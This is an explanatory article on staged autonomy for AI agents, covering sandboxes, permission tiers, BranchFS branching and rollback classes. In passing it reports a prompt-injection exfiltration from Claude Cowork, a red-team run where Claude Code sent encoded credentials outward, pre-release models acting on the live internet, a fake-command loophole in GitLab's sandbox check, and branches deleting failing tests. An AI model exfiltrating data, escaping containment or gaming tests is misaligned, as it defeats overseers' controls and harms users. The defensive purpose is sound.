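# Staged Autonomy for AI Agents: Gates Between Software, Simulation, Hardware and the Physical World

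## What are the stages, and why divide an agent's work into them?

Staged autonomy is a way of running AI agents in which an agent's freedom depends on where its actions take effect. Developers can let an agent try almost anything while it works on a disposable copy of software or a computer model of a machine. They hold it to stricter conditions once its actions affect shared files, money, physical machines or people. No single standard defines staged autonomy. Its parts come from operating systems research, agent engineering, robotics, laboratory automation and vehicle testing, which each use their own vocabulary.

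An agent here is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools or machines. Most recent agents are built around a language model, but the model is only part of the system. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of agent research, describes the system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness (the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and credentials), E is the environment the system acts in, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority to it. A model's ability is a poor guide to the damage it can do, because a weak model may have broad credentials and a strong one may have none. Staging mostly involves changing the harness and the environment.

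Shared state is everything outside the agent's isolated copy, including files, accounts, equipment, materials and people. Exploration means trying actions whose effects stay inside the copy or a model, where somebody can discard them. Consequential execution means taking actions that affect shared state. The same command can be either, depending on where it takes effect. Deleting a folder is exploration when the agent does it in its own copy, and consequential execution when the agent does it on the company's file server.

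A stage is one of four settings in which an agent acts: isolated software, simulation, hardware under test conditions, and live physical operation. Each stage has its own safety posture, meaning the permissions, limits, monitoring and stop mechanisms that apply there. A gate is a check that an action or an agent must pass before moving to the next stage. It may be an automatic test, a person's signature, or both.

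### The four stages

Security engineers have long used the word "sandbox" for an environment that restricts what an untrusted program can reach. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) extends the term to any bounded, instrumented experiment on an AI system. It describes such an experiment by eight components: the system under test, the model of its environment, the boundary, the inputs an experimenter can vary, the measurements, the means of intervention, the preserved evidence, and the residual risk that crosses the boundary despite the controls. In one example, a warehouse robot is tested on a stand, with a model in place of the warehouse and a real gripper handling a contained load inside a guarded work cell. A safety relay trips if the gripper exceeds the permitted force. The stand does not represent contact with people, so that remains a residual risk.

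The same components allow a comparison of the four stages.

| Stage | What is real | What a model or substitute replaces | What a mistake can harm | Who or what can stop the agent | What evidence the stage yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated software | The agent's code, tools and files, in a private copy | Outside accounts and services, and any machine | Nothing in shared state while the isolation holds; computing budget, and any secrets inside the copy | The operator, or automatic limits on time and access; discarding the copy ends the matter | Test results, and a record of what the agent tried |
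| Simulation | The control program, in some tests exactly as it will later run | The machine, its materials and its surroundings | As above, plus any live service that the control program can reach | The operator, by halting or resetting the simulation | Repeatable records of behaviour under modelled conditions, including dangerous ones |
| Hardware under test conditions | Devices, wiring, timing, motion and heat | The rest of the environment; harmless materials may replace hazardous ones | Equipment, and anyone within reach of it | A person at the machine, and interlocks or emergency stops that work independently of the agent | Measured timing, calibration and response to faults |
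| Live physical operation | Everything the agent acts on | Nothing, though a model may run alongside for comparison | People, equipment, materials, third parties | The operator on duty, independent stops, and the institution that can suspend the work | Records of interventions, incidents and gradual change |

Suppose a chemist asks an agent to find a heating schedule for a reaction, which sets how fast to warm the flask, to what temperature, and how long to hold it there. The agent begins in a private copy of the laboratory's code, where it writes a program that generates and scores schedules. In one version it confuses Celsius with Fahrenheit, and in another it overwrites a settings file. Neither mistake matters, because the chemist can discard the copy.

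The program then runs against a simulated heater and flask. One schedule heats the simulated mixture past its boiling point, a useful finding that takes a few seconds of computing. The simulation cannot reveal anything its builders left out, such as a temperature probe whose readings lag behind the liquid's actual temperature.

Next, the agent controls the real heater, with water in the flask. Zhu and Cai recommend hardware trials of this kind, with inert materials, conservative limits and an independent measurement of the machine's state. The heater overshoots its target by a few degrees, so the agent slows the last part of the heating. A bad command could now crack the glass or scald someone. Water also gives off no heat of reaction, so a heating schedule that is safe with water might still let the real mixture run out of control. Finally, the agent heats the reagents, which are lost if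 the run goes wrong. The chemist approves that run first, and a thermal cut-out works whatever the agent does.

Singh and colleagues use a finer sequence of six steps and define each by the assumption it relaxes. An offline benchmark fixes the observations and the scoring, so it gives error estimates but does not test feedback. Pure simulation lets the system's actions change what it observes next, but introduces modeling errors. Software-in-the-loop testing (SiL) connects the real control software to the simulated environment, which exposes integration faults but risks leakage through the network. Hardware-in-the-loop testing (HiL) connects real devices, so engineers can measure timing and fault response, but they can also break something. A supervised field trial exposes the system to real operating conditions under restricted authority, which adds risks of direct harm and loss of privacy.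 Monitoring after deployment drops the last assumption, that conditions will stay the same. It provides evidence of drift, but it leaves data exposed for as long as it runs and depends on timely repairs.

The fit with the four stages is close but not exact. Benchmarks belong to the isolated software stage, but an agent that edits and tests code in a copy already gets feedback from its own actions, which a fixed benchmark does not allow. Pure simulation and SiL fall under simulation, HiL under hardware, and the field trial and monitoring under live operation. Grouping SiL with simulation hides a hazard that Singh and colleagues point out. Once the control software uses production interfaces, a stray credential can let it affect shared state even though the machine is simulated.

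Stages in software and simulation let an agent make most of its mistakes where nobody needs to watch. Putting the agent on the real machine from the start, with a person watching, would be simpler, but close supervision is demanding and becomes less effective over time. Zhu and Cai note that confirming every action can cancel the value of delegating the work, and that people who see too many approval prompts grow used to them.

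The stages also cannot replace one another. A field trial, as Singh and colleagues observe, cannot recover an unlogged software race (a fault that appears only when two processes run in a particular order), and a simulation cannot establish how quickly a physical relay responds. Separating the stages helps with diagnosis too. *PhyAgentOS* (2026) describes an operating system for robot agents and reports tests first in idealised conditions, then in simulation, then on hardware, with the same files and runtime throughout. The developers can therefore trace a fall in performance to a particular layer, provided nothing else changes between tests.

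Passing one stage does not show that an agent would pass the next. Singh and colleagues ask whether an agent's success at tasks on self-hosted copies of websites shows that it would be safe with real accounts. They grade the evidence for that claim "absent", because under their rule a claim is only as strong as its weakest necessary support, and these tests do not show that permission gates would contain an agent with a real account's authority.

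### Where the effects land, and who decides

Stages describe where an agent's actions take effect. The level of autonomy is a separate scale that describes who decides on each action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It sets out five levels, each named for the user's role, and illustrates them all with the same agent, tools and request for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

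At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and does the work while the agent suggests search queries or summarises a page on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who divides a plan with the agent and can take over any part of it. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for guidance, and the user can comment or pause it but may have no way to take direct control. At level 4 the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, needs a password, or needs a signature for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer with activity logs and an emergency off-switch.

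The model, tools and environment stay fixed across all five levels, so the example supports the essay's main claim that autonomy is a design decision. Developers can also keep the level fixed and change the setting. The heating agent could reasonably work at level 5 in its copy of the code. According to the essay, full autonomy may be justified in a closed environment whose effects cannot reach the outside world. With reagents in the flask, the chemist would probably want level 4 at most. But developers can choose other combinations, such as a level 5 agent with access to a live bank account, or a level 1 assistant in a simulation, which would be harmless but slow.

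Writers on agents often conflate the two scales. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) uses "stages" for assisted, collaborative, supervised and governed agents. Those are degrees of human oversight, and an agent could pass through all of them while its effects stayed in the same environment. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, distinguishes autonomy from capability, which it treats as performance on benchmarks.

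*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates oversight from operational reach and concludes that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action itself and on how hard it is to undo in practice, regardless of who authorised it. For example, a manager's approval does not make a bank transfer reversible. Zhu and Cai add persistence as a separate dimension, which is how long an agent's goals, memory and credentials last. A credential that still works after its task ends is a hazard at any stage and at any level of autonomy.

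### Why stage order is not harm order

The four stages are ordered by how much of the agent's physical environment is real, but the potential for harm doesn't follow the same order. A robot arm in a locked cage can wreck itself and whatever it is holding. A payment sent from a laptop can empty an account, and a faulty package in a public software registry can run on strangers' machines before anyone notices. The stages describe the path to deploying a physical machine, so they don't fit live digital services. A payment goes directly from software to shared state, without passing through the simulation or hardware stages.

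*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into tiers by the permissions they need. A read-only tier covers browsing files and logs. A sandbox-edit tier lets the agent change code and run tests in an isolated workspace. A full-access tier covers network access, credentials, deployment commands, package publishing and destructive file operations. The paper calls for mandatory human gates in the full-access tier because the consequences can extend beyond the sandbox.

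Zhu and Cai reach a similar view starting from physical systems. A short request from one program to another may affect a live bank or hospital, while a laboratory controller that can run only approved procedures behind interlocks may deserve more trust than a software agent with unrestricted network access. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence*, that digital research has its own risks, including sensitive data, expensive computation and outputs that could be misused. Isolation can also fail, as it did when Anthropic's pre-release models took unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests, which the company reported in August 2026.

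Engineers can use the stage to decide which physical protections to install, such as a guard around a heater. The amount of scrutiny an action needs depends instead on how far its effects can spread and whether anyone can reverse them.

### An action crossing, and an agent promoted

People use "approval" for two different events. When the chemist reads one schedule and lets the heater run it, a single action crosses a boundary. The chemist has checked only that action, with those temperatures and the flask in its current state, and the agent's authority stays the same afterwards. When the chemist instead tells the agent that it may run any schedule below 80 °C without asking, the agent gains standing authority, which is promotion. Because nobody has seen those future schedules, the case for promotion has to rest on the record of past runs and on limits that hold whatever the agent proposes.

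Yao and colleagues' plan includes both. Their research system, BLAZE, is at a step they call D0, where it reviews literature, writes code and runs simulations. At D1 it would check laboratory protocols offline, without moving any equipment. At D2 it would operate approved instruments, and a person would approve each run and its limits. At D3 a person would approve a range of low-risk conditions, and the system would adapt its experiments within that range.

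D2 therefore allows only single crossings, while D3 grants standing authority. Yao and colleagues require much more before D3, including repeated evidence from D2, gathered separately for each instrument and class of hazard, and an independent safety review. Their principle is that a system should not be allowed to do more just because it has become more capable. D1 to D3 exist only on the roadmap, so the plan shows how careful designers think about promotion, but not yet whether these conditions are enough.

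*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines an agent's "Allowed Autonomy Level" by how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume for the agent. Whatever the agent's test scores, someone therefore has to take responsibility for promoting it to a higher level.

Agents that work only in software can go through comparable steps. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends a pipeline that starts with replays of known failures, then moves to simulation, sandboxed tool use and deliberate attacks. The agent next runs in shadow mode, on real inputs but with every side effect blocked, and then in a canary rollout, a limited release with fast rollback. The paper also recommends replaying past failures after every change to the model, its memory policy or the software that wraps its tools. This implies that ongoing permission to act belongs to a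 particular version of an agent and has to be reconsidered after an update.

In practice, approving an agent's actions and promoting the agent can be hard to tell apart. The Knight Institute essay lists "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem at level 4. A reviewer who approves a hundred actions without reading them has in effect promoted the agent without anyone weighing the evidence or recording a decision.

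### Origins, and the lack of a standard

The simulation and hardware stages come from in-the-loop testing, in which engineers connect production software, and then real controllers, to a simulated vehicle or plant. The best-known precedent for levels of autonomy is the SAE J3016 standard for vehicles, which Qi and colleagues describe as running from level 0 (no driving automation) to level 5 (full automation). Those levels measure how much of the driving the system does. Vehicle engineers use a separate scale for where a vehicle may operate. Qi and colleagues describe rollouts that move from a closed course to shadow operation and then to a limited operational design domain (the stated conditions for safe operation).

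There is no common version of either for AI agents. Singh and colleagues describe six steps, Yao and colleagues four, and Qi and colleagues seven. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines five autonomy levels, from A0 (observe only) to A4 (act and delegate authority to other agents), and states that it does not claim they are universal.

Zhu and Cai doubt that a single number can describe a system's autonomy. One laboratory system may plan new experiments but need a person to carry samples between instruments, while another runs day and night on a fixed protocol. They would rather have developers report separately who chooses the goal, who converts it into actions, what the physical controller can do, which constraints hold outside the model, how success is measured, and who is responsible for unexpected consequences.

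## How can an agent explore freely in software without changing anything shared?

The private copy in the heating example protects the chemist's files only if the agent can't get out of it. Telling the agent to stay inside isn't enough, because an instruction makes leaving less likely but not impossible. Engineers therefore enforce the limits outside the agent, in the operating system or in a separate machine. They have to restrict which files the agent can change, which network addresses it can contact and which credentials it holds, and decide how long its machine lasts.

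### Building the private copy

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that checks inside the agent program are insufficient because a coding agent has to run the software it writes. Such a check can inspect a command before it starts, but not the processes that the command then launches. For example, an agent with permission to run a test suite can write a test that deletes a folder, and the check will inspect only the command to run the tests. Operating-system limits apply to every process inside the sandbox, however it started.

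The usual rule lets an agent write files only inside one project folder, the workspace. Some files in the workspace also need protection. A shell startup file runs whenever someone opens a terminal, and a hook (a command that the agent program runs when a certain event occurs) often runs outside the sandbox. An agent that could edit either could plant a command that later runs with the user's full permissions. NVIDIA's security team recommends blocking agents from changing their own configuration files, even when a user is willing to approve the change.

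Limits on reading are often much looser. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, including credential files, unless the user blocks access. This makes the network limit important. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, an earlier guide to the same feature, explains that the file and network limits depend on each other. A compromised agent could send out the keys that log in to other machines if the network were open, or alter the system to regain network access if there were no file limits.

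In a common design, the sandbox can reach the network only through an outside proxy, which checks each requested address against a list of allowed ones. An entry on that list can permit more than intended. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack on Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work. Hidden instructions in a file led Claude to upload other files from the workspace to Anthropic's own file service, using the attacker's key. The proxy let the upload through because Cowork cannot work without contacting that address. Anthropic concluded that allowing an address means allowing every function at that address, and added a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token.

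Another experiment at Anthropic shows why the agent shouldn't hold credentials at all. In February 2026 a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so the model's defences against hostile web pages and files had nothing unusual to detect.

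An agent can use a credential without seeing it if it holds a placeholder token and the proxy substitutes the real key in requests to approved addresses. The agent then can't leak the key but can still misuse it, since a request to delete a database would authenticate like any other.

The last decision is where to run the agent's code and how strongly to isolate it. Anthropic's chat service runs code on the company's servers in a container (a packaged environment with its own files), and the files last only for that session. Claude Code applies the operating system's restrictions to individual commands on the user's computer. This adds little delay, but the commands still share a kernel (the core of the operating system) with everything else. Cowork uses a virtual machine with its own kernel. NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel, and also recommends managing the sandbox's lifetime so that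 code and secrets don't accumulate in it.

Stronger isolation has drawbacks. Corporate security software can't inspect the inside of Cowork's virtual machine. When the virtual machine failed to start, the agent inside it couldn't help the user find the fault, so Anthropic moved the agent's decision-making outside and kept only code execution inside. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, similarly runs the agent on trusted infrastructure and sends its commands to a sandbox.

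### Fork, explore, commit

A sandbox confines an agent's mistakes, but it doesn't by itself let the agent try several ideas at once and keep only the good one. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) proposes an operating-system mechanism for this, called a branch context. Developers currently improvise with temporary folders, cloned containers or the version-control program git, but Wang and Zheng argue that these methods are slow and miss changes. A snapshot of the files an agent edited, for example, doesn't record what an installation command changed elsewhere.

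A branch context gives each attempt a private view of the files and its own group of processes. If B is the starting state and Δᵢ holds the changes made in branch i, the branch sees B overlaid with Δᵢ. Δᵢ starts empty, so creating the branch copies no files. When the branch first modifies a file, Wang and Zheng's filesystem, BranchFS, copies the whole file into Δᵢ and sends later reads and writes to the copy. This is called copy-on-write. If the branch deletes a file, BranchFS records a marker in Δᵢ so the original doesn't reappear from B.

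Suppose the chemist's scoring program crashes whenever a temperature log has a gap in it. The agent forks three branches from the same workspace. The workspace is the frozen origin, which stays read-only while the branches exist. All three branches then run at once, and none can see the others' changes:

- Branch 1 edits the log reader to skip the gaps.
- Branch 2 edits the same reader to estimate the missing temperatures, and deletes a filter that the program no longer needs.
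- Branch 3 leaves the reader alone and installs a newer version of a library.

Branch 1 fails its tests because skipping the gaps makes the heating period look shorter than it was. It aborts, BranchFS discards Δ₁, and the other two branches continue. Branch 2 passes its tests and commits. BranchFS applies the deletion to the workspace, copies in the edited reader, then advances a counter that invalidates the remaining branch. Branch 3 passes its tests a few seconds later, but its commit fails with a "stale" error because the workspace has changed since it forked.

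Wang and Zheng call this rule "first commit wins". It avoids merging two sets of changes, which the prototype can't do. But it selects the fastest acceptable fix, and Branch 3's may have been better. BranchFS's accompanying Python library offers other patterns, including one that runs every candidate and commits the one with the highest score.

Branches can also nest. Branch 2 could fork two branches of its own, one that fills each gap with a straight line and one that repeats the last reading. The winner would commit its changes to Branch 2, and they would reach the workspace only if Branch 2 committed.

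Committing to a workspace that other people use is consequential execution, so it needs a gate. In the example, the tests are the gate, but they work poorly if the agent can edit them, because a branch that deletes the failing test would pass sooner than one that fixes the program. Wang and Zheng let the developer define success, and the developer should keep the tests where the branches cannot change them.

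The measured delays are small. On a six-core computer with 8 GB of memory, creating a branch took 292 microseconds for a folder of 100 files and 310 for one of 10,000, so the time hardly depends on the size of the project. Committing 1 KB of changes took 317 microseconds, 100 KB took 514, and 1 MB took 2.1 milliseconds. BranchFS read a large file at 19% of normal speed, or 82% in a mode that bypasses BranchFS for unmodified files. A single call to a language model takes 0.1 to 10 seconds, so users would be unlikely to notice these delays.

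Wang and Zheng call the evaluation preliminary. They timed individual filesystem operations on one machine, taking the median of ten trials, and did not measure agents at work. Copying whole files would take longer in a project with large datasets. Nobody has yet built the other half of the design, a Linux system call named branch(), which would reliably end a losing branch's processes and stop branches from interfering with one another.

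BranchFS also does not isolate every write. A symbolic link is a file that redirects to another location, and one that points to an absolute path outside the branch leads to the real file. An agent that writes through such a link could change shared state, so branches still need a sandbox around them.

### Three permission tiers

Products often reduce the choice of limits to three tiers, as in OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Codex. In the "read-only" tier, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In "workspace-write", it can edit files and run routine commands inside the workspace. The "danger-full-access" tier removes the file and network limits. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer beta system that keeps the three tiers and allows finer rules, such as making a project writable while keeping its password files unreadable.

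These tiers resemble the ones in *Code as Agent Harness*, but the middle tier there covers work in an isolated workspace, while in a coding product the workspace is usually the user's actual project folder. Anthropic warns that any sandbox with write access to a project can still modify its code. Work in the middle tier therefore counts as exploration only when the folder is a disposable copy or when version control lets the user recover the earlier files. Codex accounts for this at launch by recommending write access for folders under version control and read-only access for the rest.

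The safety of the top tier also depends on where the agent runs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* suggests running Codex with full access inside a container when the container is the intended boundary. This is much safer than full access on a laptop, although a malicious project could still steal anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials. OpenAI permits only the two lower tiers for its own use of Codex.

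Tiers set what an agent can do, and a separate approval policy sets when it must stop and ask. Limiting what the agent can do can reduce how often it has to ask. Anthropic reports 84% fewer permission prompts after adding a sandbox to Claude Code, because commands inside the sandbox no longer needed individual approval.

### How current products differ

Claude Code, Codex, Amazon's Strands Box and GitLab's agent platform all limit access to files, networks and credentials, but they enclose different parts of the agent. The table summarises their documented defaults, using Help Net Security's *Strands Box* for Amazon's product and *Remote execution environment sandbox* for GitLab's.

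| Product | What the sandbox encloses | Network access | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Shell commands and the processes they start, once the user turns the sandbox on | No addresses allowed at first; new ones normally need approval | Readable unless the user blocks them or substitutes placeholders |
| Codex on the user's computer | Commands that Codex runs, including tools such as git | Off | Finer rules can make chosen files unreadable |
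| Codex in the cloud | A container that OpenAI manages | On during setup, off once the agent starts | Available during setup, removed before the agent starts |
| Strands Box | The agent, with four policy checkpoints | Only what a rule permits | Placeholders for configured keys |
| GitLab | The agent's whole job | The job's own machine, the GitLab site and GitLab's agent service | Login keys unreadable; only necessary variables supplied |

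The cloud version of Codex separates setup from agent work. Installing a project's dependencies may require a network connection and secrets such as a password. OpenAI allows both during setup, then removes the secrets and, by default, cuts the connection before the agent starts.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only part of what the agent does. Permission rules govern the agent's own file-editing tools instead, and local programs that connect it to other services run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. The settings determine who approves the retry, and in the most permissive mode nobody does. Administrators can disable these retries. To put everything behind one boundary, the user has to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

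Even in an isolated environment, an agent may need to read a customer file and send a web request, and doing one after the other could leak the file. An ordinary allowlist can miss this because it checks each action separately. Strands Box sends shell commands, Python code, calls to outside tools and network traffic through four checkpoints that share one history and apply a policy written in a language called Dogwood. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), writes that "the policy layer is the only way out of the box." The checkpoints refuse any action that no rule permits.

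A rule can therefore block web requests after the agent has read customer data, even if a shell command read the data and a Python script makes the request. Brooker's other examples include allowing an agent to publish code only after the tests pass and capping its payments at $100 a day. In an AWS demonstration, an agent may post to the messaging service Slack three times in ten minutes. If it tries a fourth time, the system refuses and names the rule, so the agent can tell it should wait.

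If a user gives the agent direct access to a file, reads and writes to that file bypass the policy engine and leave no record in the history. A rule about customer data would then miss any customer data in that file, so users have to route sensitive files through the checkpoints. Brooker also acknowledges that bugs in the extra code could let an agent bypass the policy, and that the rules can look hard to read. AWS suggests having coding agents write the rules, but a person still has to check that they express the intended limits. Strands Box is a developer preview for recent Macs, and Dogwood is still changing. According to InfoQ (2026), planned additions to Dogwood include rules about what must eventually happen and rules for handing work between agents.

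### When the sandbox cannot start

GitLab's agents run as automated jobs, and each job tries to start Anthropic's sandbox software before the agent begins. If the software is missing or lacks the privileges it needs, the job logs a warning and runs anyway without the network rules, so it can contact any address its host machine can reach. Engineers call this failing open. Claude Code also fails open by default, running commands unprotected when its sandbox can't start.

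A warning lets work continue when a failure would stop it. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) records that a configuration change in June 2026 stopped new projects on the default setup from running agent jobs while the sandbox was on. The sandbox's network proxy could not handle a type of connection that the jobs needed, and GitLab classed the outage as severity 2. An engineer who has just dealt with such an outage has an obvious reason to prefer a warning.

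A fail-open default defeats the purpose of the stage. If the sandbox fails, the agent keeps the freedom that the private copy justified, but its actions now affect shared state. Nobody has approved that change, and a warning in a log may go unread until the job is over. Failing closed stops the job, which does little harm during exploration because someone can repair the sandbox and run the job again.

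Both companies offer a setting that makes the software fail closed. GitLab administrators can require the sandbox, and individual projects can't override this. But GitLab documents a loophole. The check looks for a command with the sandbox's name, so a project that supplies its own container image can pass it with a fake command. GitLab recommends a host firewall to restrict jobs that run without the sandbox. The firewall would also restrict a job that uses a fake command, because the project doesn't control the firewall.

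### Stand-ins for outside services

A private copy of the code doesn't include the outside services, such as a bank or airline, that an agent may need to call. This is a particular problem in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it make many attempts and strengthening whatever scored well. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a form in which a program, such as a unit test, awards the score. An agent that repairs code can train this way with only a sandbox and some tests, but one that books flights or issues refunds needs a service that responds to it.

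Training an agent on the real service would be a bad choice because trial and error produces many wrong actions, and on a live payment system each one might move somebody's money. Trainers also need comparable attempts to start from the same state, or a high score could reflect an easier starting point. Verma notes that earlier reinforcement learning research relied on simulators that researchers could reset at will, but no airline will restore its seat map to an earlier state thousands of times a day.

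Trainers build a mock back-end, a program that accepts the same requests as the real service but works on an invented database. They can reset the database before every attempt and inspect it afterwards to see, for example, whether the agent refunded the right customer exactly once. But the agent may also learn the mock's peculiarities. If every mock payment succeeds immediately, the agent gets no practice with a payment that times out after the money has moved, and might learn to retry whenever it sees an error.

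Writing a mock for each service is laborious. ToolEmu, a test system that Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoided this by using a language model to simulate the tools. The model read a tool's description and the agent's request, then generated a plausible response. Researchers could test how an agent handled a bank account without building a mock banking service, but the test depended on how accurately the model simulated the bank's responses. The test suites AppWorld and τ-bench, both from 2024, went back to working programs with databases, where a scorer can check the final records directly.

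### What a branch cannot hold

A mock doesn't help when the task requires the real service. The BranchFS prototype isolates only files, and Wang and Zheng state that aborting a branch does not reverse network traffic or commands to devices. For example, aborting a branch would not recall an email the agent had sent. A payment may be refundable, but the refund is a new transaction and doesn't erase the first.

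Wang and Zheng propose "effect gating" as future work. The system would hold a branch's outgoing actions until the branch commits, and discard them if it aborts. This works for an email, because the agent can usually continue without a reply, but not for a call whose answer determines the next step. For example, an agent can't choose a seat until the airline has listed the free ones. If the system lets the request for that list through, aborting the branch can't take back the information the airline has received.

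Suppose that, before running its tests, each of the three branches in the chemist's example had emailed the laboratory to say the crash was fixed. BranchFS would still leave the workspace with only Branch 2's changes, but the laboratory would have three emails, two of them about fixes that no longer exist.

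## Which actions can be undone, and what helps when they cannot?

People use "rollback" to mean resetting an agent's memory, reversing a half-finished workflow, or undoing an effect on the outside world. A developer could therefore fairly say that BranchFS had rolled back the losing branches, even though emails from those branches had already gone out. Only undoing the outside effect would deal with the emails, and that may be impossible.

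### Three kinds of rollback

An agent's memory is the easiest thing to roll back. An agent built on a language model works from a text record of the conversation and its tool results, so deleting the end of that record returns the agent to what it knew earlier. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) describes an agent's state at time t as a pair (Eₜ, Wₜ), where Eₜ is the information the agent has accumulated and Wₜ is what its actions have changed in the world. Software can always roll back Eₜ, but how much of Wₜ it can roll back depends on which actions the agent took.

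Products with a "rewind" function restore Eₜ and at most a small part of Wₜ. When a developer rewinds an agent built with Google's Agent Development Kit, the model no longer sees the later interactions, but the developer has to restore any outside systems. Claude Code can also restore files, but according to Anthropic only those Claude changed with its editing tools, so rewinding wouldn't bring back a file Claude deleted with a shell command. The equivalent function in Anthropic's toolkit for developers doesn't cover files on a network, or folders the agent created, moved or deleted. *Checkpoints and rewind*, the guide for the coding agent Kiro, describes checkpoints that restore files and a separate fork operation that returns to an earlier point in the conversation. A user who does only one of these may end up with an agent whose memory doesn't match the files.

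Workflow rollback reverses or offsets the completed steps of a task that failed partway, for example by cancelling a booked flight when no hotel is available. External-effect rollback undoes something that has already taken effect elsewhere, such as a payment.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. None of them reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it used. The count combines all three kinds, so the number that can undo an outside effect is almost certainly smaller. Ding and colleagues ran extra searches for work on rollback and related subjects, which makes it less likely that they missed it. However, they call their figures scoping estimates, and a survey of research papers is weak evidence about commercial products.

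### Why restoring a checkpoint can repeat a payment

Suppose an agent pays an invoice, then crashes before recording the payment. The operator restores the last checkpoint, which was saved before the payment. The agent's memory now lists the invoice as unpaid, so the agent pays it again.

Ordinary programs guard against duplicate payments by attaching an identifier to each request. A retry carries the same identifier, so a bank that keeps a lasting record of completed requests can recognise the duplicate. *Agent libOS* (2026) lists this among the mechanisms that make outside effects safer to retry. The safeguard can fail with a language model, because the model composes the request afresh after a restore and may write a different reference number. The bank then accepts the retry as a new payment. *ACRFence* (2026) describes this failure and collects reports of related problems with tool calls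 in 12 agent frameworks. It proposes keeping a record of irreversible effects that constrains what the agent can retry after a restore.

The harness, then, should generate the identifier and store it somewhere that the checkpoint doesn't overwrite. This works only if the bank checks for duplicates, since saving a request locally can't make up for a receiver that doesn't (*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, 2026). An error message doesn't prove that nothing happened, so if the bank offers no duplicate check, it is safer to look up the account's transactions before trying again.

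### When an action can be undone exactly

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full. The actor must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help. No outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log might meet the first condition but not the other two.

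They use these conditions to sort tool calls into five classes.

| Class | What recovery requires | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading rows from a database | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost, that leads to an acceptable state | Creating a database table, which the agent can delete but which may leave a small internal trace | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
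| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab that holds unsaved text | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough | Sending a document to people outside the organisation | Never act without explicit authorisation |

Each call has its own class, because the same tool can read one file and destroy another. If a call has several effects, the worst one determines its class. An unclassified tool counts as R4.

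Preparation can change an action's class. One database tool in the study makes each update permanent before reporting back, so a later rollback command cannot cancel it, and Waghmare and Sufi label the tool R4. When their test program saved the old values first, a second update could restore them. Under their rules, an organisation can treat a prepared action as R1, but only if the software confirms the saved copy before the agent acts. If saving fails, the original class applies.

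An undo command may also work only in some circumstances. In ordinary cases, git's documented way of undoing a commit restored everything the researchers measured. When a merge was pending, it restored the files but lost the record that a merge was under way. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered text from a rich-text editor. The tests used different browser setups, so they don't show that the browsers themselves caused the difference.

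Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as R4, even if the agent can delete the stored message afterwards. The right answer seems to depend on the content. A correction can repair most of the damage from a wrong meeting time, but it can't make the recipient forget a password.

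### How the classes performed

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 in R0, the class for tools that change nothing, and 115 in R4, the top class. R4 therefore contained more than half of the tools that change anything.

These labels are drafts that the researchers prepared with AI assistance, and the check on them was weak. Sufi, one of the two authors, rated 148 of the tools, in 139 cases by approving a rating that an AI system had proposed. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. The disagreement was greatest in R1, where the suggested policy lets an agent act first and notify afterwards. Sufi reviewed all 31 R1 tools and moved 30 of them to higher classes. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery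 and whether an outsider might have seen the change.

Tool developers can attach hints to their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into classes and compared them with the draft labels for 481 tools, finding differences for 118. No combination of hints maps to R2, and ten tools labelled R4 had hints that mapped to R0. The draft labels are uncertain too, so the comparison cannot show which method is right.

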